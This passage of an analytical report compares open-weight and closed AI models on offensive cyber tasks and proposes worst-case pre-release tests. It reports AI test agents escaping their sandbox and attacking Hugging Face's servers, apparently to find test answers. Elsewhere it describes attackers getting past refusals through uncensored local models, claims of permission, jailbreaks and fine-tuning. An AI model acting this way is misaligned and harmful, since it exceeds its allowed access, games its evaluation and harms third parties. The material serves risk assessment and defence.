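To find out whether scaffolding narrows the gap, an evaluator needs four scores: each model in a plain agent, and each model in whichever scaffold suits it best. These give two gaps:

gap with plain agents = closed model's plain score − open-weight model's plain score

gap with best scaffolds = closed model's best score − open-weight model's best score

Here are some invented scores.

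| | Plain agent | Best scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Closed model | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points | |

The scaffold nearly doubles the open-weight model's score, but the gap to the closed model stays at 20 points. Comparing the open-weight model in its best scaffold with the closed model in a plain agent, 55 against 50, would wrongly suggest that scaffolding had more than closed the gap.

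If the test is too easy, a gap can also shrink because a closed model that starts near the maximum score has little room to improve.

Scaffolding can also widen a gap. Naptime helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a weak open-weight model could fall behind a strong closed one in the same way. In the Linux tests by Probst and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and the closed GPT-4o mini performed equally at first. Scaffolding techniques without a hint left them three tasks apart, and adding a hint closed most of that gap.

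Few studies report all four scores. Most tests that include both kinds of model run them in the same scaffold, so they measure a single gap and can't show whether the scaffold changed it.

### Open and closed models in one scaffold

In Koyalwar's audit for the security company ProjectDiscovery, four open-weight models between them solved 52 of the 54 websites, and the closed models solved 48. Koyalwar doesn't count this as a win for open-weight models, because changing the scaffold alone moved the result by more than that four-website difference.

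The score of 52 also pools the results of four models. Kimi K3 did best with 45, and the other three solved seven websites that it missed. Pooling models is much like giving one agent several unusually varied attempts. An attacker could do the same cheaply, since Kimi K3's run through all 54 websites cost $24.09 and no open-weight model's run cost more than $36.64.

Both totals are close to the maximum, so a better model could not score much higher. The comparison also excludes the best closed models. All the closed models came from Anthropic, and the newest was Opus 4.8, because Mythos and Fable refused the work even after Koyalwar went through the company's verification for security researchers.

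In David and Gervais's comparison, Kimi K2 beat GPT-5.2 by two percentage points, or four extra successes in 200 runs, which could easily be due to chance. But Kimi K2 was much cheaper, at $0.047 per confirmed vulnerability compared with $0.258 for GPT-5.2. The target programs were tiny, however, so the result provides little evidence about attacks that need memory and planning.

In *Open weight models vs frontier models*, Hacktron, which sells automated security testing, ran eight models separately in its own scaffold. It counted the real vulnerabilities each model found in Fider, a full open-source application for collecting users' feedback. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, though Hacktron calls the gap narrow. The test covered only one codebase, so the result may not hold for others.

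### Small models and the Mythos flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased old flaws the model had found, including one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler one in OpenBSD. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code containing these two flaws to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it.

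Memory probably doesn't explain these answers, since OpenAI released gpt-oss eight months before Anthropic's announcement. Similar tests on newer models need more care. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. Fort's company, AISLE, sells such a system. The models in this test did not have to search for the relevant code, because Fort had already isolated it. Fort asked about it in a single question and gave the models no tools. A real search might cover hundreds of thousands of files.

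*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the OpenBSD question contained a hint about the kind of mistake to look for. It also describes a test by Semgrep, which sells code scanners, that removed most of this help. Semgrep ran open-weight models and closed models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in Claude Code and told them to find vulnerabilities in the file that contained each flaw. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed out the right function. The missing help therefore mattered to both kinds of model.

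A second problem is false alarms. A model that flags all code as vulnerable would have passed the original FreeBSD test. After a reader objected, Fort gave six of the models the FreeBSD code before and after the fix, three times each. Every model reported the flaw in the old code every time, but three also reported a flaw in the repaired code every time. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run.

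False alarms matter more in a large search because nearly all code is sound. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed. A model that catches all ten but also flags 5 percent of the others produces about 500 false reports, so only about 2 percent of its reports are real.

A scaffold can deal with both problems by narrowing the search and requiring proof of each report. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) describes such a scaffold, in which an orchestrator that never reads the code keeps a journal and sends other agents to investigate. These agents guess at a flaw and test the guess by running code. Provos, who had added the OpenBSD flaw in 1998, first tried the system on that code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system found the flaw but didn't prove it. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it produced a working demonstration.

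After improving the instructions, Provos switched the model to the open-weight GLM-5.1 and left the rest of the system unchanged. The system found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library and produced a test that confirmed it. This is better evidence than Fort's because the agent had to search for a flaw that nobody had reported. It doesn't measure the gap between open and closed models, since the closed models worked on different software. Provos also used Opus 4.7 for the deeper analysis of the flaw's severity.

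### What $85 buys

Prices from AISI show how many attempts a cheap model could make on an expensive model's budget. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. Suppose that V4-Pro had a 2 percent chance of completing the attack on each run, and that the runs were independent:

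chance of at least one success in 71 runs = 1 − 0.98⁷¹ ≈ 76 percent

If its true chance of success were zero, neither 71 runs nor 71,000 would produce a success. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the latest version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs. The model with a 2 percent chance per run would need 46 runs, costing about $55, to have the same 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

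The usual ten runs are too few to distinguish a 2 percent success rate from zero, because a model with a 2 percent success rate has an 82 percent chance of failing all ten. Ruling out a 2 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence would take 149 failures in a row, which would cost about $177 with V4-Pro.

The 76 percent figure assumes the attempts are independent. If they were as closely related as in the earlier gpt-oss example (α = 0.44), 71 attempts would be equivalent to only 6.5 independent ones, and the figure would fall to about 12 percent.

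The price advantage also nearly disappears for the stronger of the two open-weight models AISI tested. A range run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, so $85 pays for slightly fewer than two runs. V4-Pro is much cheaper, but it didn't get as far through the network.

Prices per token can mislead, because models use different amounts of text to do the same job. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a ratio of 45 instead of 71, apparently because V4-Pro used more tokens. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, which makes it a better bargain than its range price suggests. Both comparisons cover only tasks that the cheaper model could already do reliably, and the ratios could be quite different on harder ones.

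In Provos's scaffold, GLM-5.1's lower price per token did not make it cheaper to use than Sonnet. GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per investigation, while Sonnet and Opus used about 10 million. An investigation with GLM-5.1 therefore cost roughly the same as one with Sonnet, about $30. Koyalwar found a hundredfold difference in cost between the cheapest and most expensive models, with open-weight and closed models mixed throughout the range.

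These prices are for hosted services. Someone who wants to avoid monitoring may not be able to get them, because running a model privately requires owning or renting the machines.

### When a failed attempt has consequences

On AISI's ranges, an agent can fail 70 times and start again. On a live network, any failure might alert someone. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker locked out for good. With no limit on attempts:

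chance of ever succeeding = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If an agent has a 2 percent chance of success per attempt (p), and each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected and ending the attack (d), the attacker succeeds 29 percent of the time, however much money they have. An agent with a 60 percent chance per attempt would succeed 97 percent of the time against the same defences. Raising d to 20 percent would cut the weaker agent's success rate to 9 percent and the stronger agent's to 88 percent, so detection hurts the weaker agent far more.

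Attackers can avoid some of this by switching to a similar company after each failure, or by testing their attacks privately on software they can copy.

### Turning public fixes into exploits

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox web browser. The attacks used the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users.

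KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes a test in which researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release date. Their only instruction was to look for fixes that users didn't have yet, and the model got no human help after that. Mozilla had described the fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones concerned security. It then chose which flaws to use and how to combine them.

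The attack counted as a success if merely opening a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The time limit was 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

The $1,000 excludes the cost of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would have to build or obtain something similar, but could reuse it for each new release.

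In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a published fix to gain control over memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file. It diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that weren't working and added more stages until the attack succeeded. Earlier open-weight models lacked this kind of persistence on long attacks.

However, the six successes aren't independent evidence, because all the attacks on the most recent versions needed the same additional unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Repeating the test on newer versions would show how much of the result depended on that flaw.

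Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, even though the researchers also spent about $100,000 on computing there, enough to pay for about a hundred successful Firefox runs. They don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. But the failure does show that a large budget for repeated attempts doesn't always make up for an agent's limited abilities.

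The nearest result for a closed model comes from Anthropic, which gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches. The model built working exploits for eight of them. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, built fewer. These results can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic scored each patch separately, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes in a release and needed only one that worked. If each patch offered an 8 in 18 chance and a release contained five suitable ones, a model would succeed against about 95 percent of releases. The goals also differed, since Anthropic's exploits had to run the attacker's code and GLM-5.3 only had to read a file.

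The researchers described the work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise. The model never refused, and no provider's safeguards interrupted the work, so an attacker wouldn't have needed an uncensored version.

Defenders can shorten the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

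### Small models on ordinary hardware

GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer, but *Tiny Enough to Break In* tests what a small model can do without special training. The researchers ran an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary hardware and connected it to a practice machine full of known weaknesses. The agent had a limited number of attempts per service to gain verified control.

The model gained full control through some of the services, with no person or cloud service involved in its decisions. But it completed only 10.9 percent of the checklist, which gave no credit for useful discoveries unless they led to control of the machine. It invented commands, misread output and repeated actions that had already failed.

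Conventional software in the scaffold also handled much of the attack. It scanned the machine, ranked its services by how promising they looked and blocked commands that were bound to fail. A leading model would probably have done far better with this much help on such an easy target, though the researchers didn't test one.

A small model may be unable to use a more demanding scaffold. Provos tried a small distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger model), and it couldn't run his workflow. Small models can recognise some serious flaws when shown the code, as in Fort's test, but they are still poor at carrying out a whole job.

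### Where the gap closes

Open-weight models come closest to closed ones on short tasks where success is easy to check and the agent has a hint about the flaw. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym benchmark. CyberGym gives the agent a description of the flaw along with the code. When the benchmark's creators left out the description, the models of the time solved only 3.5 percent of the tasks, according to Koyalwar. When GLM-5.3 worked on Firefox, the published fixes gave it a similar hint.

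The closed models still lead when the agent has to find flaws without being told where to look. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* found that GLM-5.3 matched Opus 4.8 at about a seventh of the price but trailed Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The results also varied in a way that Semgrep hadn't yet explained. The cheapest models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, were usually right when they reported a flaw but missed most of the flaws.

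Repeated attempts could help, because the code doesn't change between runs and each run may find something new. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* cites an experiment by the hacker LiveOverflow in which small models, run several times, found the same flaws as large ones. He didn't measure false alarms, which would accumulate with every run unless the scaffold tested each report.

The gap is wider when an agent has to turn flaws into a complete attack. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Cloudflare saw a similar difference between Mythos Preview and other frontier models, according to its report, which ndurner quotes in *Pablo Ruiz shared his CodeCome vulnerability discovery harness last week*. The other models would find an interesting flaw, explain why it mattered and stop, while Mythos Preview went on to combine it with others. Since they all had the same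 scaffold, the difference came from the model.

GLM-5.3 did join several stages together in its attacks on Firefox, so this weakness isn't permanent. Better training may have done more to fix it than better scaffolding. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the security team Winfunc is removing parts of its scaffold because current models no longer need detailed instructions for finding and checking flaws. It has kept the parts that coordinate jobs, remove duplicates and validate findings, which make the results of many cheap attempts usable.

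## Have attackers used such systems, and how would anyone know?

At least one attacker has used such a system. In November 2026, security researchers described a person in Taiwan whose team of hacking agents included uncensored models running on local machines. Other attackers have used open-weight models through hosted services, where the host could have monitored them. In some attacks, investigators can tell that an AI agent did the work but not which model it used.

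### Uncensored models in an attack agent

The best evidence comes from *BOSSAI*, an investigation by the security company Acronis of a lone operator who built a system of 12 agents. Some agents maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The system used open-source penetration-testing platforms. The operator aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, emergency services and military systems. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency-service providers, and the theft of medical and personal data.

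The operator switched to uncensored models running locally after trying commercial and Chinese open-weight models. The commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Replies from several of them included requests for proof that the work was legal, and Acronis doesn't know whether a forged letter would have worked. The Chinese models also refused, and their replies included lectures on computer-crime law.

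GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, but those tasks had no victims. This operator was attacking real organisations, so removing refusals mattered in this case.

The local models were less effective than the commercial ones, and the operator's modest hardware limited their performance. They made mistakes and produced more output than one person could easily check. The operator had told the agents not to ask for help, and they skipped some promising targets, including a Honduran military base, because they classified those targets as outside their task. The breaches resulted from models, tools and one person working together, so they don't measure what the uncensored models could do alone.

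Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes another case, in which researchers watched an attacker give up on a model with safeguards and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Most of the attackers the researchers studied had an easier time than the one in Taiwan, because the model complied once they told it they had permission.

### Open-weight models on hosted services

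DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models but also runs them as a service. An attacker who uses the service gets an open-weight model but not the privacy of running it locally.

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had connected DeepSeek's service to Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold, and sent the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram. In one session in May, the agent chose which software to attack, downloaded public exploit code and looked for vulnerable systems. It found 25,209 systems in China that ran one popular program, sampled about 100 of them and identified three with a vulnerable version. Unit 42 found no record of human input after the initial task.

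All the agent's attacks failed because the targets' settings blocked them. The hacker caused the confirmed damage by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 plausibly considers the agent's failure a narrow one, since systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to the same attacks.

*Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes a more damaging campaign. The attackers used Claude Code as the scaffold for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which worked out ways around defences and wrote scripts. Claude Code ran the commands and managed fake login pages. Requests in this setup go to whoever hosts the model, so Anthropic may have seen little of the attack even though it makes Claude Code.

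The attackers took the names and national ID numbers of government employees from a Thai system. They also broke into two Taiwanese companies and an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints. People were still closely involved. Test entries in the Thai database suggest that someone was working in it directly, and inconsistent file names suggest several operators. Hunt.io's evidence confirms that the attackers used an open-weight model in successful attacks, but it doesn't establish whether they ran the model themselves.

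A campaign that began on 25 September 2026 seems to have needed much less human work. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that one hacker's agents attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker did nothing after starting the agents, which ran on DeepSeek and Claude Code and used about $5,000 of tokens.

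The campaign cost $50 per breach and about $4 per website attacked. Only 8 percent of the attacks succeeded, but at that price a hacker who doesn't care which companies get breached can afford the failures. The total doesn't show how much of the work DeepSeek did, so the campaign is better evidence of what cheap agents can do than of what open-weight models can do.

### Models as helpers

Some attackers use a model for advice and programming but carry out the attack themselves. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AI models wrote the attack plans and much of the software. In one case, the attacker gave a model a full map of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked for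 a plan to reach more machines.

The attackers got in through weak passwords, then stole complete password databases from several organisations and targeted their backup servers. Attackers often do this before locking a victim's files for ransom, though AWS doesn't report that these attackers locked any. They struggled whenever the situation differed from the plan. They couldn't fix a failed exploit, and they moved on to easier targets when they met good defences. An agent with a working feedback loop might have corrected some of those failures.

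AWS says that the attackers who breached the 600 FortiGate firewalls used at least two commercial AI providers, but doesn't name them. The names in the common description, "a DeepSeek and Claude attack", come from a separate investigation by researchers called Cyber and Ramen. According to Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns*, they found an exposed server with 1,402 files, including Claude's output and logs that indicated the use of DeepSeek. An open-weight model probably helped, through a commercial service, but people directed the attack, so it doesn't count as the work of an open-weight agent.

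Malware can also call a model while it runs. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LAMEHUG, which used a hosted Qwen model to write commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. The following month, the security company ESET announced PromptLock, apparently the first ransomware built around a language model. It used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and it had no victims.

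### Attacks by an unknown model

Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack on the government in July 2026. Over about four days, agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* adds that some clues point to a Chinese-language operator, but neither the government nor Dream, the company that investigated, has confirmed who it was.

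Dream also argues that teams of agents built on free open-source models have cut the cost of attacks faster than the cost of defence. The attackers in this case could plausibly have used an open-weight model, but a general argument about the tools available to attackers is not evidence that they did.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes another agent, which has no fixed model. It searches the internet for models that anyone can reach and uses them to plan its attacks. Symantec caught it with a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI model. The agent's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, which told the model to find targets, steal data and passwords, and install software that generates cryptocurrency. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

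Symantec's decoy didn't carry out any of this, and Symantec has documented no harm to victims. The hijacked model could be an open-weight one on a company's own server or a closed one that the company pays for. The operators included a jailbreak, so they evidently expected some models to refuse. Using someone else's model also hides the attacker. A provider that notices the abuse will find the victim's account. If the model runs on the victim's server, no provider is involved.

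### Why the record is thin

When an attacker uses a closed model, the developer can discover the attack from its own records. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage*, the company spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims.

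None of that is possible when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quotes Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin, who says that such an attacker operates with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". That is true of providers but too strong for defenders, who can still record what an intruder does on their networks, although those records may not show which model generated the commands.

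This difference in visibility can distort the public record. Suppose that attackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with local open-weight ones. Providers detect and publish 20 percent of the closed-model attacks but can't see the local ones, and outside researchers discover 2 percent of all attacks through the attackers' mistakes. The public would then learn of about 22 attacks with closed models (1 − 0.8 × 0.98 = 21.6 percent) and only two with open-weight models. At these invented rates, closed-model attacks would look about eleven times as common as open-weight ones, even though the two are equally common.

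The known cases are also biased towards careless attackers. The FortiGate attackers, the hacker in Unit 42's report and the group that Hunt.io investigated all left their files on servers that anyone could read. In Unit 42's case, the hacker sent the agent a command through Telegram, and it responded by sharing the hacker's whole home folder on the internet, including passwords for AI services and the logs of its own attacks. A more careful attacker with a local model might leave no evidence for investigators to find.

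Misuse of a hosted tool can also go unnoticed. Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026) describes a ransomware group that used a commercial coding assistant for hundreds of malicious operations and was discovered because it left a server unsecured.

Such attacks may also be rare. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to get around GLM-5.2's refusals within about a week of its release. But Baker said that much of the AI-generated malware in circulation was poor, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. The struggling operator in Taiwan fits that description. The number of public cases doesn't show how much of their rarity is due to attacks staying hidden and how much to attackers' lack of skill. Baker's assessment also predates GLM-5.3,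 which is much better at writing exploits.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and that the agent's scaffold seemed to be based on a security research tool. Hugging Face could not identify the model, but suggested it was either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions.

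Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The company had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got out and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Woodward and Rogoyski object to news stories that said the models had "gone rogue", because people had chosen to disable the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly.

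OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by comparing their records. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew they were stolen. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

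The match therefore depended on stolen credentials, a server name and an account, not on any recognisable pattern in the models' behaviour. If a private attacker had used an open-weight model, no second company would have had records to compare. Investigators would have needed the attacker's own files, as they had in the cases from Unit 42 and Hunt.io.

OpenAI's records helped only once someone examined them. Without that examination, a developer can have complete logs of an attack by its own models and still learn of it from the news. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, eight days before the alert that exposed it. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led staff to find agents from the same kind of test misusing an internal server, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test.

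The intrusion also shows that the circumstances of an attack can mislead people about which model was used. The attacker was skilled, ignored every usage policy and used a scaffold built for security research, all consistent with an uncensored open-weight agent. Anyone who classified the case as an open-weight attack on 16 July would have been proved wrong within a week.

### Defenders and open-weight models

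Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. The requests contained large amounts of the attacker's commands and code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that this analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

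Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that restrictions on closed models may be making people less safe because they stop defenders from using the best tools. However, Hugging Face presents its experience as a reason to prepare and explicitly not as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Supporters of open-weight models think the models help defenders more than attackers, and Forlini cites the Hugging Face case as an example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that the same models could lead to widespread and devastating attacks. One successful investigation isn't enough to settle the question. Much like Hugging Face, the operator in Taiwan had to run models locally because hosted models refused to help. Hugging Face did better partly because it had the hardware for a large model, while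 the operator had to use weaker ones. A criminal group with more money could buy similar hardware, and a small company under attack might not have it.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. Developers of closed models can also give trusted defenders wider access. OpenAI has a programme for this, but added Hugging Face only after the attack.

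## How should a worst-case assessment test these systems?

A worst-case assessment tests the strongest agent that a plausible attacker could build from a model, not just the model as the developer ships it. Developers need this assessment before they publish the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody can reverse a release, which makes every step before it more important. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but worry about the few who are highly motivated.

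### Which agent to test

The evaluator should test a copy of the model that no longer refuses requests. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a low score that depends on refusals holds only until someone alters the model. Removing refusals may also damage a model's abilities, so the evaluator should run the original too and count the better result. Comparing the two versions shows which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of skill. METR (2025) asked OpenAI for this breakdown when it reviewed the company's tests of gpt-oss. But removing refusals creates a more dangerous model, which the evaluator has to guard. OpenAI never released the weights of its altered versions.

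Both copies should run in a strong plain coding agent and at least one specialised scaffold. The plain agent shows what an attacker could do with a program that anyone can install, while a specialised scaffold may make the model more capable in long attacks. The choice of plain agent matters, since scores varied widely among the three that Dhakal and colleagues ran with the same model. Each extra scaffold requires another full set of runs, so a sensible compromise is to try several on a few practice tasks and run the full set only with the best ones.

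Small details of the set-up also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics tests without a short prompt from Z.ai specifying the format of its answers. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on a common programming benchmark, and thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, scaffold and token budget.

### How much effort to allow

Evaluators should raise the number of attempts and the token budget until scores level off, because a low score may otherwise reflect those limits more than the model's ability. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results for two time limits on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks with two hours per task and 130 with six, while the closed GPT-5.6 Sol went from 216 to 293. Neither score had clearly levelled off at six hours, and the gap between the two models was wider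 than at two.

Some scores may not level off at any affordable budget. Wei and colleagues note that the average score after k attempts often follows a curve of this form:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

Here a sets the score on the first attempt, and b sets how quickly the score rises with more attempts. If a is 1.2 and b is 0.3, an agent solves 30 percent of tasks in one attempt, 65 percent in 32 and 76 percent in 128. Going from 64 attempts to 128 adds almost 5 points, and each doubling adds at least 2 points until about 4,000 attempts.

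An evaluator needs two stopping rules. The test could end when doubling the attempts adds less than 2 points to the score, or when the cost passes what the assumed attacker would spend. The evaluator should report which rule ended the test and how fast the score was rising at that point.

Fine-tuning needs a limit too, and researchers have chosen very different ones, from Wei and colleagues' $36 to OpenAI's seven figures. Wei and colleagues prefer a fixed budget partly because lawmakers have proposed similar limits. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered modified versions of a model up to a set amount of further training. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, offers another possible limit. It describes a hostile group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months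 with up to €1 million. The EU wrote that description to help protect unreleased weights from theft, but it would also suit a criminal group that retrains a public model.

Testing at two budgets, one for a lone criminal and one for an organised group, would be more informative than testing at either alone. Testing at the larger budget is expensive and requires training equipment that many evaluators lack. Any budget limit also excludes some scenarios. METR's review, for example, did not cover the possibility that a company with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate work and publish the result.

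### Targets and scoring

The agent should face targets it could not have seen in training. Planting a new flag before each run, as Dhakal and colleagues did, stops the agent from submitting a memorised flag but not from reusing a memorised solution, so at least some tasks should be new. Experts have to write them, which is expensive, and outsiders can't check results on tasks that stay private. Including some public tasks lets evaluators compare their results with those of others.

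The evaluator should choose scaffolds and training settings on one set of tasks and measure the final score on another. Otherwise the best of several configurations may have scored highest partly by luck. Wallace and colleagues used the Cybench puzzles to decide when to stop training gpt-oss and kept the professional-level CTF tasks for the final test.

Puzzles and ranges can lead to different verdicts on the same model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of one copy of Kimi K3 on three sets of tasks. The model did well on bounded technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's long attack scenarios, but it finished none of the open-ended research tasks on real targets. An evaluator who used only one set would have called the model highly capable or harmless, depending on which. Ranges cost more to build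 and run than puzzles, so evaluators usually have only a few.

A worst-case assessment should report single-attempt and repeated-attempt scores separately, because repeated attempts are possible only when the target can be reset. Published scores often don't make this distinction clear. For example, Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 combines the milestones the agent reached across three revisions of each task, and the model card gives no single-attempt figure.

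Evaluators should run all of these tests on isolated machines. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test with some safeguards off, and this design calls for agents that don't refuse any request.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to publish a new model, and an evaluator has 100 unseen puzzles and a 30-step range to test it. Before testing, the evaluator decides that the developer should hold back the weights if any version of the agent solves at least 60 percent of the puzzles within 32 attempts, or if its true chance of completing the range is above 10 percent. The scores in this example are invented.

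| Set-up | Refusals | Puzzles, one attempt | Puzzles, up to 32 attempts | Range runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat test | Intact | 4% | 9% | Not tested |
| Plain agent | Intact | 31% | 52% | 0 of 30 |
| Plain agent | Removed | 33% | 55% | 0 of 30 |
| Specialised scaffold | Removed | 37% | 63% | 2 of 30 |
| Specialised scaffold, model fine-tuned | Removed | 44% | 68% | 7 of 30 |

In the chat test, the model scores far below both limits, and the developer would publish it. The plain agent scores much higher but stays under both limits, with or without refusals. The specialised scaffold raises the puzzle score above the 60 percent limit, and after fine-tuning the agent almost certainly exceeds the range limit too. On these results the developer should withhold the weights, but an evaluator who stopped after the third row would have approved the release.

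The number of range runs matters as much as the number of set-ups. An agent with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all 30 runs only 4 percent of the time, so the plain agent's zeros are reassuring. Two successes are weak evidence that the true rate is below 10 percent, because an agent with that rate would get two or fewer 41 percent of the time. Seven successes would suggest a higher rate, because a 10 percent agent would get seven or more only about 3 percent of the time. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. At that price, 30 runs cost $1,380 and the four agent rows together cost $5,520. Expert time and fine-tuning would probably cost much more.

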